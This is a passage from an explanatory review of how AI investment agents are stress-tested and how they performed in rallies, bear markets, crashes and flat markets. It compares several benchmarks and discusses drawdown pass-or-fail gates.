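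expected bond move = correlation × (bond volatility / share volatility) × share move

If shares have a volatility of 18%, bonds have a volatility of 6%, and their correlation is −0.3, a 30% fall in shares implies a 3% gain in bonds. If the correlation is +0.3, the same fall implies a 3% loss in bonds.

In *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, Sparviero and Viola (2026) imposed an 11% fall on European government bonds over 58 trading days, to match August to October 2022, and simulated the other markets from five years of data. In the median simulation, European shares rose 12% and US shares rose 11%, whereas the real shares fell. The simulated range does include large losses, but an evaluator who used only the median would have tested a bond crash combined with a share rally.

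### Why diversification fails in a crisis

Correlations between shares tend to rise when markets are in trouble, so diversification measured in calm markets overstates the protection. For a portfolio of n equally weighted shares with the same volatility and the same correlation between each pair:

portfolio volatility = share volatility × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × correlation)

Ten shares, each with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.2 with the others, make a portfolio with a volatility of 10.6%. If the correlation rises to 0.8, as in FinSkillBench's scenario, portfolio volatility rises to 18.1%. Shares also become more volatile in a crisis, and if their volatility doubles as well, portfolio volatility reaches 36%. Diversification therefore removes almost half of the risk in the calm market but only about a tenth in the crisis.

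Sparviero and Viola also argue that correlations averaged over a whole history are inadequate for building stress scenarios. They instead estimate correlations from days that resemble the shock, but such days are rare, so the sample is small. *AI trained on fundamentals says which stocks will crash in sync* (Mannix, 2026) reports on a neural network that models correlations without any history of returns, an approach that might help with newly listed companies.

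### Generated paths and reverse stress tests

Even a good list of scenarios covers only a few of the ways a market can fall. Simulation can produce thousands more, but *A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) points out that naive simulations can pair a sharp rise in rates with implausible inflation or asset prices. Deo argues that a model can also match every market's volatility and correlations and still simulate large losses through the wrong combination of shocks.

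Deo's own method stretches real data by multiplying the largest risk factor in each observation by a chosen number and smaller ones by a smaller multiple. If the chosen number is 2, factors of 9 and 1 become 18 and about 1.2. In two simulated financial networks, the method reproduced the pattern of extreme losses even where rival generators produced no extreme cases.

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable loss, such as a breach of the owner's drawdown limit, and searches for what could cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) notes that the search can be anything from a written narrative to a full model. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) defines the formal version as a search for the most likely set of market moves among all those that cause a loss above the threshold.

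Suppose the owner of the 60/40 portfolio can't accept a 25% loss. The portfolio reaches that loss whenever

0.6 × fall in shares (%) + 2 × rise in spreads (points) = 25

A 42% fall in shares with no change in spreads would be enough, and so would a 25% fall with spreads up five points. The most likely combination is a 35% fall in shares with spreads up about two points. This assumes that annual share returns and spread changes follow normal distributions centered on zero, with standard deviations of 20% and 1.5 points, and that falls in shares have a correlation of 0.6 with rises in spreads. If the two were uncorrelated, the most likely combination would be a 39% fall with spreads up only 0.7 points. The owner can then judge whether such a market is unlikely enough to accept the risk.

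Searching for scenarios that would cause a given loss is much harder for an AI investor that keeps trading, because the loss depends on its decisions as well as on prices. The evaluator has to rerun the system on every candidate path, which can get expensive with a language model. But the search may find causes that nobody would have listed, such as three false recoveries in a row or a single misleading headline.

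### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can also write the scenarios. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) asked them for severe but plausible cases for the G7 economies in late 2026. The model received economic projections for each country and one of 30 story prompts. Some runs also included recent headlines or profiles of similar countries. The model returned figures for GDP growth, inflation and interest rates, along with a rationale. Automatic filters then removed implausible answers. GPT-5-mini produced 627 acceptable scenarios out of an intended 840, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B produced 307.

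Soleimani simulated 63-day losses under the scenarios for a portfolio of 60% US shares, 30% government bonds and 10% gold. The table shows expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. The percentages in the last column are Soleimani's ratios multiplied by his baseline.

| Case | Multiple of baseline | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2000–2025 | 1.00 | 9.3% |
| Most generated scenarios | 1.10–1.20 | 10–11% |
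| Worst generated scenario | 1.35 | 12.6% |
| Covid, 2020 | 0.52 | 4.8% |
| Financial crisis, 2008–2009 | 2.07 | 19.3% |

Soleimani concludes that the scenarios are moderate stress, well below past crises. That is true of 2008 but not of Covid, at least on this common baseline. Covid probably looks mild because the 63-trading-day window starts at the February peak and ends in May, after much of the rebound.

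The severity also depends heavily on how the scenarios are translated into losses. The figures above use a simple linear translation. With another method, which leaves average returns at zero and raises volatility, the same scenarios come out at 2.7 to 3.0 times the baseline, worse than 2008. The linear translation may also contain an error. As printed, a deeper recession increases a factor that moves with US shares, which would raise their expected return unless there is a sign change that the paper doesn't mention. Neither translation includes credit spreads or a loss of liquidity, so the pipeline couldn't represent the spread shock in the 60/40 example.

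A language model may imagine only the crises it has read about. The experiment's most severe scenarios included a respiratory outbreak, financial contagion and a commodity crash, all of which have happened before. But Soleimani supplied the story prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the model would invent by itself. The choice of prompt also affected the losses far more than the headlines did.

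The filters probably make the problem worse. They reject any change in GDP above ten points and any interest rate above 15%. Britain's GDP fell by about 20% in the second quarter of 2020, and the US policy rate came close to 20% in 1981, so the filters would have rejected two events that happened. Human committees and historical replays are also limited to what people remember or can imagine, so generated scenarios still seem useful as extra candidates for a person to review. Soleimani proposes this use, and warns that institutions relying on similar models may test against similar scenarios.

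### What a replay leaves out

In a replay of past market data, the market doesn't respond to the system's trades. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) describes replays as highly realistic and adequate when the orders are small. A replay is therefore adequate for a $100,000 account trading a large index fund, but not for a bank selling billions of dollars of corporate bonds.

In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) placed one large order in a replay of recorded orders and another in an artificial market where 100 simple trading programs could react. In the replay, the price jumped and then drifted back toward its original path, because the recorded orders kept arriving regardless. In the artificial market, it settled at a new level. They don't claim to know which result is more realistic, but they note that the lasting effect fits existing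 models of price impact better. If large orders also have a lasting effect in a crash, a replay understates the cost of large sales.

Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, also shrinks in a panic. A common rule of thumb estimates the price impact of an order as the daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily volume. For an order of 1% of daily volume, the impact is about 0.1% when daily volatility is 1% and 0.5% when it is 5%. If usable volume also halves, the 0.5% rises to about 0.7%. A backtest that charges the same fee every day leaves out this increase, even though a system that reacts strongly to price swings is likely to trade most in a panic. Many similar systems selling together would raise the cost further.

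Delays can cost far more than fees. Suppose a system issued a sell order after the close on Friday 13 March 2020, and a human adviser approved it on Monday afternoon. The S&P 500 fell 12% that Monday. A replay that fills the order at Friday's close would leave out that loss.

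## How AI investors have done in each kind of market

An AI investor can lose less than the market in a fall because it adapts, selling as conditions worsen, or because it never held much stock. A fund that always keeps 55% of its money in cash gives similar protection without AI, but it misses part of the gains whenever the market rises.

You can't tell these cases apart by the size of the loss. The table shows how three hypothetical systems would perform if the market fell 10% in each of two half-years and then rose 25% in the third, while cash earned nothing.

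| System | Share in stocks, by half-year | Return at the low | Return after the rise | Beta | Alpha per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 45%, 45%, 45% | −8.8% | +1.5% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Sells and buys back | 80%, 10%, 80% | −8.9% | +9.3% | 0.70 | +2.5% |
| Sells and stays out | 80%, 10%, 10% | −8.9% | −6.6% | 0.20 | −2.5% |

At the low, the market is down 19% and all three systems are down about 9%. Their results diverge only during the rebound, so a test of how well they adapt has to include the rebound.

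### Separating exposure from skill

The last two columns come from fitting a line through each system's three returns. A beta of 0.45 explains everything the cautious system earned. The system that bought back has a positive alpha because it held more stock in the rising half-year than its average in the falling ones. The system that sold and stayed out has a negative alpha. So alpha can come from good timing as well as picking good shares, and an evaluator needs the system's holdings over time to tell which.

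Exposure to the market isn't the only kind that matters. Wang, whose benchmark rta-bench-1 replays three US markets, fits four exposures to each agent's daily returns:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The market factor is SPY's return minus the return on US Treasury bills. Size is small companies' return minus SPY's, and growth is the Nasdaq 100's return minus SPY's. Momentum is the return of the best third of the benchmark's stocks minus that of the worst third, with stocks ranked by their return from six months ago to one month ago.

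Returns that look like skill when compared with the market alone can disappear once the extra factors are included. In 2022, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.4% while SPY lost 18.6%. A mix of 55% SPY and 45% cash, which has the same beta of 0.55, would have lost nearly 10%. Style exposures account for the whole gap of about ten points, since the agent's four-factor alpha was −0.5%. Most of the agents leaned away from growth stocks that year, when the Nasdaq 100 fell by about a third.

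Avoiding growth stocks in 2022 may have been a good decision, but an investor can get the same tilt cheaply from an index fund, and it would have cost money in a year like 2020. A tilt is better evidence of skill if the agent changes it at the right times, and a single year is too short to judge that.

### Early claims and longer tests

The first results for language model agents looked very good. *FinMem* (2023) introduced an agent of the same name that retrieves past events from a layered memory before it trades. The agent beat buy and hold whether it retrieved 1, 3, 5 or 10 events from each layer. But tests of this kind covered very few stocks over short periods. According to Li and colleagues, FinMem was tested on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents, a later system, on three stocks over three months.

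FINSABER, a long-run test, began with a rerun of FinMem on four of its original stocks, from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla was 61.8%, but the reruns gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Both reruns still beat holding Tesla, whose share price fell 20.5%. On Microsoft, FinMem's reported gain was 23.3%, but the reruns lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o, while holding the share gained 21.2%.

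Li and colleagues then extended the test to the two decades before 2024. FinMem kept a small lead on Tesla, with 42.2% a year against 37.8% for holding the share, but on Netflix it earned 12.6% a year against 23.9%. Even this comparison uses four famous winners. For a fairer test, they drew shares from the S&P 500's past membership lists, including companies that later left the stock market. They used four selection methods, which reached between 63 and 91 different companies each. An agent traded each share separately, and the results are averages across shares. With five shares picked at random for each period, the results were:

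| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 35.1% |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 28.1% |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 24.2% |

FinAgent is another early language model agent that can also use tools and read charts. FinAgent and FinMem both had smaller drawdowns than buy and hold, but their returns were much lower, and the shortfall was far too consistent to be chance. FinMem also traded heavily, paying five to nine times as much in commissions as FinAgent relative to its size.

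FinAgent's one good result was on shares that had recently risen, where it earned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buy and hold. Its alpha there was 6.6%, but the result was so noisy that luck alone would produce an alpha that large about a third of the time. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, lower than buy and hold's 0.38.

The paper's best-known finding comes from splitting the results by calendar year. Buy and hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 in bull years and −0.28 in 2008, the only bear year. FinAgent's ratios were 0.12 and −0.38, and FinMem's were −0.19 and −0.97. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents take too little risk in bull markets and too much in bear markets.

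The agents did worse than buy and hold in both, but the Sharpe ratios don't support this explanation very well. A portfolio that is half in the market and half in interest-bearing cash has the same Sharpe ratio as the market, so caution alone can't lower the ratio from 0.61 to 0.12. Badly timed trades or trading costs could. Caution could also lower the ratio if idle cash earned nothing in the backtest while the formula still subtracted the 3% risk-free rate. FinMem's betas of 0.2 to 0.5 also seem low for an aggressive investor.

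Simpler methods did better. ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a price from its own past values, had a positive Sharpe ratio in bull, bear and sideways years. But FINSABER tested GPT-4o, an old model, so its results are only weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Newer models in several periods

For PORTBENCH, Zhao and colleagues let ten models from 2026 divide money among a much wider set of assets, up to 98 in all: 43 shares and share funds, 16 commodities, 15 bonds, 10 real estate assets, 10 cryptocurrencies and 4 cash funds. Each trade cost 0.15% of its value. Every model managed money for three types of investor, which gives 30 portfolios in each of four periods. The table shows how many had a better Sharpe ratio than an equal-weight portfolio of the same assets. The range covers the ten portfolios for a balanced investor.

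| Period | Decisions | Equal weight, Sharpe | Ten models, Sharpe | Portfolios that beat equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015–February 2016, volatile | Weekly | −1.05 | −0.82 to 0.29 | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| February–May 2020, crash and rebound | Weekly | −0.60 | −1.25 to 1.70 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| May–December 2022, decline | Weekly | −0.54 | −2.15 to −0.70 | 0 of 30 |
| 2024, rise | Monthly | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.84 | 15 of 30 (50%) |

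Overall, the models won 65 of 120 comparisons, or 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They won 90% in 2015–16, but for the balanced investor only one of the ten models had a positive Sharpe ratio in that period. The others won by having a less negative ratio than equal weighting, which doesn't always mean a smaller loss.

No model did consistently well either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best ratio of the ten balanced portfolios in 2015–16 and the worst in 2020. Zhao and colleagues don't fit a factor regression, so their comparison shows when the models did well but not whether they adapted.

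Wang's benchmark is better suited to that question because it records each agent's holdings every day. Six models traded shares in 56 large US companies, with at most ten positions at a time, and uninvested money earned the Treasury bill rate. The models ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial ones, so none was among the strongest available. Wang collected 91 runs, some of them blind, with company names and dates hidden. The table gives average returns for the blind runs, with market betas in brackets.

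| Portfolio | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (0.59) | +0.4% (0.55) | +25.4% (0.34) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (0.35) | −3.7% (0.29) | +0.9% (0.30) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (0.59) | −5.3% (0.58) | +16.9% (0.50) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (0.70) | −8.4% (0.46) | +13.7% (0.47) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (0.23) | +1.4% (0.01) | +7.4% (0.23) |
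| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (0.19) | −1.6% (0.25) | +10.6% (0.19) |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal weight, same 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend following | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. On its own, this is weak evidence against skill, because a year of daily returns is a short sample. A typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 points, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This nearly rules out a useful amount of skill on average. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

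Wang also replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with an expected average of the 50th if they had no skill. When Wang did the same for whole portfolios, the agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile.

### Comparing the agents with a fixed mix

We can better judge whether the agents adapted by comparing them with a hypothetical investor who never reacts to anything. On an average day, the agents held 57% of their money in stocks in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020. Suppose the investor knew each year's average in advance, put that fixed share into the equal-weight portfolio of the 56 stocks and left the rest in cash.

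| Period | Share in stocks | Fixed mix | Average of the blind runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally | 57% | about +8% | +5.5% |
| 2022 bear market | 44% | about −4.5% | −4.0% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | 49% | about +20% | +8.9% |

The estimates assume that cash returned 3% over the 2026 period, 1.5% in 2022 and 0.5% in 2020. The gaps for 2026 and 2022 could be noise, since two runs of the same model often end several points apart. The agents gained almost nothing by changing their holdings in the slow decline. The gap for 2020, the crash year, is much larger. Changing holdings that year seems to have lowered their return by about 11 points, although some of that loss probably came from the stocks they picked.

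Wang's list contains companies that are large today and therefore did well in the past, which makes the fixed mix a slightly unfair benchmark. But the agents chose from the same list, so they had the same advantage.

### Rising markets

The agents in rta-bench-1 fell behind in the 2026 rally mainly because they held too much cash. None of the six models matched SPY on average, and the best earned less than half as much as the trend-following rule. This is consistent with what Li and colleagues concluded about older agents, and this time the agents' holdings confirm it.

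Language models don't always hold too much cash, though. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu and colleagues had ten models trade the Chinese shares in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. The models saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The index rose 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it. Market movements contributed 29.5 to 42.5 percentage points to each model's return, so the models must have kept most of their money in shares.

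The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to maximize their benchmark score and suggested keeping 1% to 3% in cash as a buffer when buying. Wang's prompt specified no trading style, but it included a market label, which could be "uncertain" or "risk-off". When an evaluator finds an agent too cautious, the prompt may be the cause.

Zhu and colleagues also split the returns in more detail than a single regression would. For each day, they estimated how much the market and nine style factors moved all the shares, then applied these movements to the agent's holdings. The remainder is what the agent gained or lost by choosing particular shares. The figures below are percentage points, averaged over several runs:

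| Model | Market | Style | Stock selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 of the ten models had a positive selection result, and its 0.2 points over more than two years is effectively zero. The winners had held the right kinds of shares in a rising market. Kimi-K2.6 had similar exposures but lost money because of the individual shares it chose.

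The agents favored volatile shares that had moved a lot recently, and those same exposures could hurt them in a fall. Zhu and colleagues also tested eighteen numerical models trained on earlier Chinese data. These mostly chose less volatile shares, and fourteen of them beat the index. Their drawdowns ranged from 7% to 22%, compared with 16% to 50% for the language models. SFM, the best of them, gained 86.6% with a drawdown of 7.4%. The numerical models therefore look safer than the language models here, although the period had no long bear market to test them.

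In 2024, the rising year in PORTBENCH, half of the portfolios beat equal weighting. Portfolios that deviated more from equal weights tended to have higher Sharpe ratios but also deeper drawdowns. The models held 73 assets on average but put too much into ones that moved together, so they were less diversified than they seemed. When Zhao and colleagues evened out the weights within each asset class, keeping the same assets and class totals, estimated volatility fell by 8.5% on average.

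### Slow declines

All six models in rta-bench-1 lost less than SPY in 2022, and five of them also did better than trend following. That year was the models' best period relative to simple baselines, and an agent's developer could fairly advertise the results as protection in a bear market.

About three quarters of the cash that protected the agents in the 2022 bear market would have been there anyway. They kept 56% of their money out of stocks that year, but they also kept 43% out during the 2026 rally. The extra 13 percentage points are consistent with some adaptation to the bear market, and they saved the agents roughly 2.6 points of return because SPY trailed cash by 20 points.

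In a smaller experiment, Wang also let three models bet against stocks. This raised their 2022 return by 9.0 points compared with the same models in ordinary accounts. In 2020 it lowered their return by 14.4 points, because the agents placed their bets after the crash and the stocks then recovered. Betting against stocks that have already fallen makes money if the decline continues, so the 2022 gain is poor evidence that the agents recognized what kind of market they were in.

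PORTBENCH's result for 2022 looks much worse. None of the 30 portfolios beat equal weighting, and their Sharpe ratios averaged −1.28, compared with −0.54 for equal weighting. A stronger baseline can't explain the reversal, because equal weighting did about as badly in the 2020 window (−0.60), when the models averaged 0.07.

### Crashes and rebounds

The 2020 crash shows most clearly how Wang's agents react. When the market peaked on 19 February, they held an average of 69% of their money in stocks. By the time it bottomed on 23 March they had cut that to 14%, and by the end of June they had raised it again to only 42%.

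The selling did reduce losses as the market fell. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents started the crash with 90% in stocks and lost 16.6% by the low, about half of what SPY lost. If they had kept 90% in stocks, they would have lost about 30%.

The agents then missed much of the recovery. The S&P 500 rose about 39% between 23 March and the end of June. Even with 42% in stocks throughout, the agents would have gained only about 16%. With the 69% they held before the crash, they would have gained about 27%. They behaved much like the invented system that sells and stays out. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models with the most runs, had average alphas of −8.4% and −9.2% a year in this period. Poor timing would produce a negative alpha.

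The agents also sold too early in other periods. Across all three markets, the stocks they sold beat SPY by an average of 0.32% over the next five trading days. An instruction to hold 30% in cash in uncertain markets reduced drawdowns, but that doesn't show that the agents knew when to buy back.

News didn't help the agents sell in time. They lost 16.6% between the peak and the low with headlines and 15.9% when Wang removed all headlines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They seem to have reacted to prices, which any trend-following rule can also use.

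Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the best candidate for an exception. It beat SPY in both 2020 and 2022, with a beta of 0.34 in 2020, and it leaned toward growth stocks in the year when they did well. These results could reflect adaptation, but the model's training data covers both years, so they may instead reflect memorized outcomes. Wang also ran it only once per period, and it trailed the equal-weight portfolio by about 15 points in 2020.

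PORTBENCH's 2020 window seems more favorable, since 23 of 30 portfolios beat equal weighting, but it runs until the end of May and so includes two months of recovery. All ten models earned more for an aggressive investor than for a conservative one in this window, while nine of the ten earned less for the aggressive investor in 2022. This suggests that the amount of risk in the portfolio had a large effect on the results in both periods. Holding more risk at the start should have mattered less if the models had adapted well.

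### Flat markets

There is little evidence from flat markets. FINSABER reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.48 for buy and hold in sideways years and a slightly positive one for FinAgent. But its sideways group includes 2020 and 2022, so these ratios are weak evidence of how either performs when prices barely move.

The ten short windows in *From Knowing to Doing* are more useful, although Zhu and colleagues report only a median across all of them. In seven of the ten, the index moved by about 1% or less, so the median mostly reflects markets that ended where they began. With names and dates hidden, four models had these results:

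| Model | Median return per window | Annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −1.4% | 30 times the portfolio |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −1.4% | 74 times |
| Step-3.5-Flash | −1.8% | Not given for this setting |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −4.1% | 34 times |

Every agent lost money, even though the median change in the index was close to zero. Turnover in this table counts purchases and sales separately. Each purchase cost 0.05% and each sale 0.15%, so Opus paid about 7% a year in trading costs, or roughly 1.3% per window of 43 trading days, which accounts for nearly all of its loss. GPT-5.5 and Doubao paid only about 0.5% and 0.6% per window, so most of their losses must have come from bad trades.

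A loss of 1.4% in two months is small, but if it continued for eighteen months it would add up to about 12% without setting off a drawdown alarm on any particular day. Opus traded far less when it could see the real company names, with a turnover of 21, so an evaluator should measure trading costs under the conditions planned for deployment.

### JPMorgan's favorable results

The best evidence that AI investors can adapt to changing markets comes from JPMorgan's July 2026 simulations, in which all eight agents beat both a 60/40 portfolio and the bank's own regime model. Beating the regime model is stronger evidence of adapting, because that model also changes its holdings with the market. An agent that beats a fixed 60/40 portfolio may have done so only by holding more stock, since shares rose a lot over the two decades simulated.

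The best agent slightly outperformed the 60/40 portfolio, with lower volatility. Holding less stock is unlikely to explain this, because over such a long period it would usually reduce return as well as volatility. The result could instead come from good timing, a better mix of assets, or a model that had memorized when the crashes happened.

PYMNTS reports that this was the bank's first attempt to build an agent that identifies regimes. The article doesn't give betas or separate results for rising and falling markets, so readers can't tell whether the agents adapted. The agreement between the eight agents is also weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be, because they traded the same history and would share any advantage that came from it.

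These results deserve some weight because they cover far more time than PORTBENCH or rta-bench-1. They would be much more convincing if the bank published how much of their portfolios the agents held in stocks before, during and after each fall.

### Why the studies disagree about bear markets

Three of the studies seem to give incompatible answers about falling markets:

| Study | Bear market | Baseline | Measure | Result |
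|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2008 | Holding the same shares | Sharpe ratio | Both agents did worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | May–December 2022 | Equal weight in up to 98 assets | Sharpe ratio | All 30 portfolios did worse |
| Wang | All of 2022 | SPY | Return | All six models did better |

Much of the disagreement could come from whether performance is measured by return or by Sharpe ratio. Suppose an agent kept half its money in SPY and half in cash throughout 2022. It would have lost about 8.5%, compared with 18.6% for SPY. Zhao and colleagues subtract a risk-free rate of 4% in every period, and SPY's volatility that year was about 24%. With those figures, the agent has a worse Sharpe ratio, roughly −1.05 compared with −0.94 for SPY, even though it lost less than half as much.

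The fixed 4% rate also penalizes defensive portfolios in 2020 and 2015–16, when cash paid far less. A portfolio that avoided the Covid crash entirely and earned nothing, with a volatility of 5%, would have a Sharpe ratio of −0.8, below equal weighting's −0.60. Return and drawdown are better measures for a falling market, if the evaluator also reports exposure.

The two tests of 2022 also cover different periods. PORTBENCH's starts in May, after the S&P 500 had already fallen 13% that year but before the summer's false recovery. The index lost only another 7% by the end of December. Wang's agents traded the whole year, so they could benefit from holding cash during the early decline.

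The benchmarks also offered different alternatives to stocks. In rta-bench-1, money from stock sales automatically went into Treasury bills, which gained a little in 2022. In PORTBENCH, a model could choose among bonds, commodities, real estate and cryptocurrencies, many of which fell with stocks. In FINSABER, each agent traded one stock at a time, so its only safer option was to leave the market.

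Results also depend on which shares an agent can choose from. Li and colleagues included companies that later failed or left the index, while Wang's 56 companies are all survivors. An equal-weight portfolio of those survivors lost 12.4% in 2022, about six percentage points less than SPY did, so an agent that picked from the list at random would probably have beaten SPY even without holding any cash.

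The models also differ by a generation or more, and no study ran the same model through both PORTBENCH and rta-bench-1. Better models may explain some of the gap between the 2008 and 2022 results, but they can't explain why 2026 models failed in one test of 2022 and succeeded in the other. Differences in baselines and cash rules are more likely causes. Running one set of agents through both benchmarks, with the same measure of loss and a record of daily holdings, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

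## Pass-or-fail rules for stress results

A stress test produces a list of losses, but the person deciding whether to use an AI investor needs a yes or no. A gate is a rule that turns the losses into that answer. The evaluator should set the gate before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a rule that a favorite system passes.

The gate in PORTBENCH, the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, is a good example because it is simple and exists in two versions with different results. Call the system's maximum drawdown D(p, w) when it manages money for investor profile p in stress window w, and call the largest drawdown that investor accepts L(p). Then:

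the system passes for profile p if D(p, w) ≤ L(p) in every stress window w

PORTBENCH's stress windows are 2015–16, the Covid crash and the 2022 decline. The loss limit is 10% for a conservative investor, 20% for a balanced one and 35% for an aggressive one. Only the worst window counts, so a loss over the limit in one window is a fail even if losses in the other two are mild.

An average can hide a failure. The table shows maximum drawdowns for a conservative investor in the June 2026 version of the benchmark.

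| Model | 2015–16 | 2020 | 2022 | Average | Gate (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 6.16% | 5.03% | 12.38% | 7.9% | Fail |
| Hunyuan3-Preview | 4.05% | 9.01% | 10.40% | 7.8% | Fail |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.63% | 3.42% | 9.84% | 7.3% | Pass |

A rule based on the average would pass all three models. It would also pass much worse results, since drawdowns of 2%, 2% and 50% average 18%, which is within a 20% limit.

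Averaging across periods makes more sense for returns than for drawdowns, because a gain in one period can offset a loss in another. A drawdown limit usually marks the point where the owner would panic and sell or need the money for something else, so a small loss in 2015 doesn't help an owner who reached that point in 2022.

A verdict also has to state which investor it applies to. In the June paper's main results for a balanced investor, six of the ten models carry a failure mark, although all ten stayed within the balanced limit. A model gets the mark if it fails for any of the three investor profiles, and those six failed the conservative gate.

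### PORTBENCH's verdicts in two versions

| Profile | Drawdown limit | Passed, June 2026 version | Passed, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10% | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Balanced | 20% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Aggressive | 35% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the latest version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only model that fails the balanced gate, because its drawdown reached 22.19% in the Covid window. It had the smallest drawdown of any model in 2024, so an investor choosing on that measure would have picked it.

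The results were different in the June version, where Zhao and colleagues reported that all six failures came from the 2022 window and that every model stayed within its limits in the Covid window. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Covid drawdown for a balanced investor was 10.12% in that version. It has since more than doubled, although the model, the crisis and the limit have the same names.

The June paper's detailed table marks DeepSeek-V4-Flash as passing the conservative gate with a 14.97% drawdown, but the paper's summary counts the model as a failure. The table row exactly repeats the model's balanced results, so it is probably a copying error.

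### What changed between the versions

Several parts of the test changed at once:

| Part of the test | June 2026 version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in stress windows | Monthly | Weekly |
| Starting portfolio | Close to equal weights | Cash |
| Prompts that state the investor's limits | Included the one that asks for portfolio weights | Only those for the market view and the signals |
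| Maximum length of a reply | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

Starting in cash should have made the gate easier to pass, since a slow or cautious model avoids market losses until it buys. Weekly decisions could let a model sell sooner, but could also make it react to more false recoveries. The limit on reply length may matter because a list of weights for about 80 assets is long. In June, a model kept its old portfolio if the simulator couldn't read its weights.

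The third change seems the most likely reason for the extra conservative failures. If the prompt for weights doesn't include the cap on shares, the model can apply that cap only indirectly, through signals it produced earlier. The 2024 results fit this explanation, since nine of the ten conservative portfolios in the latest version never met both exposure limits.

The models can't be the whole explanation. The equal-weight portfolio uses no model, yet its 2024 drawdown rose from 5.09% in the June version to 6.16% in the latest one. The 60/40 portfolio's rose from 4.27% to 5.98%. The asset list, trading rules or data must therefore have changed enough to affect the drawdowns. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the reference answers used to score each stage, but that doesn't affect the drawdowns.

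Measuring how much each change contributed would require rerunning the test with one change at a time. But the comparison shows that a pass or fail applies to the whole set-up, including the prompts, assets, schedule and starting portfolio. Qwen3.6-Plus passed the conservative gate in June but fails it now. A firm that rents the same model and writes its own prompts would need to run its own test.

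### Following the rules and avoiding the loss

Investors usually set both process rules, which restrict what the system may do or hold, and outcome limits, which restrict losses. "At most 40% in shares and cryptocurrency" is a process rule, and "no drawdown above 10%" is an outcome limit. A system can satisfy either one while breaking the other.

Zhao and colleagues list both kinds for each profile on PORTBENCH's project page. The last column below is a rough calculation of what happens to a portfolio that holds as many shares as its cap allows. It assumes that shares fall 33.7%, as SPY did in the Covid crash, everything else stays flat and the system doesn't trade.

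| Profile | Most in shares and crypto | Least in bonds and cash | Drawdown limit | Drawdown at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40% | 40% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Balanced | 65% | 20% | 20% | 21.9% |
| Aggressive | 90% | 5% | 35% | 30.3% |

A conservative or balanced system could therefore stay within its exposure caps and still fail the gate. To keep the loss within the limit in such a fall, the cap would have to be about 30% for the conservative system and 59% for the balanced one. Government bonds could reduce the loss, as they did in early 2020, but they didn't in 2022.

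The profiles also limit daily value at risk (to 1% for a conservative investor), but this doesn't prevent a large drawdown either, because small losses add up. A portfolio that loses 0.9% a day is down 10.3% after twelve days.

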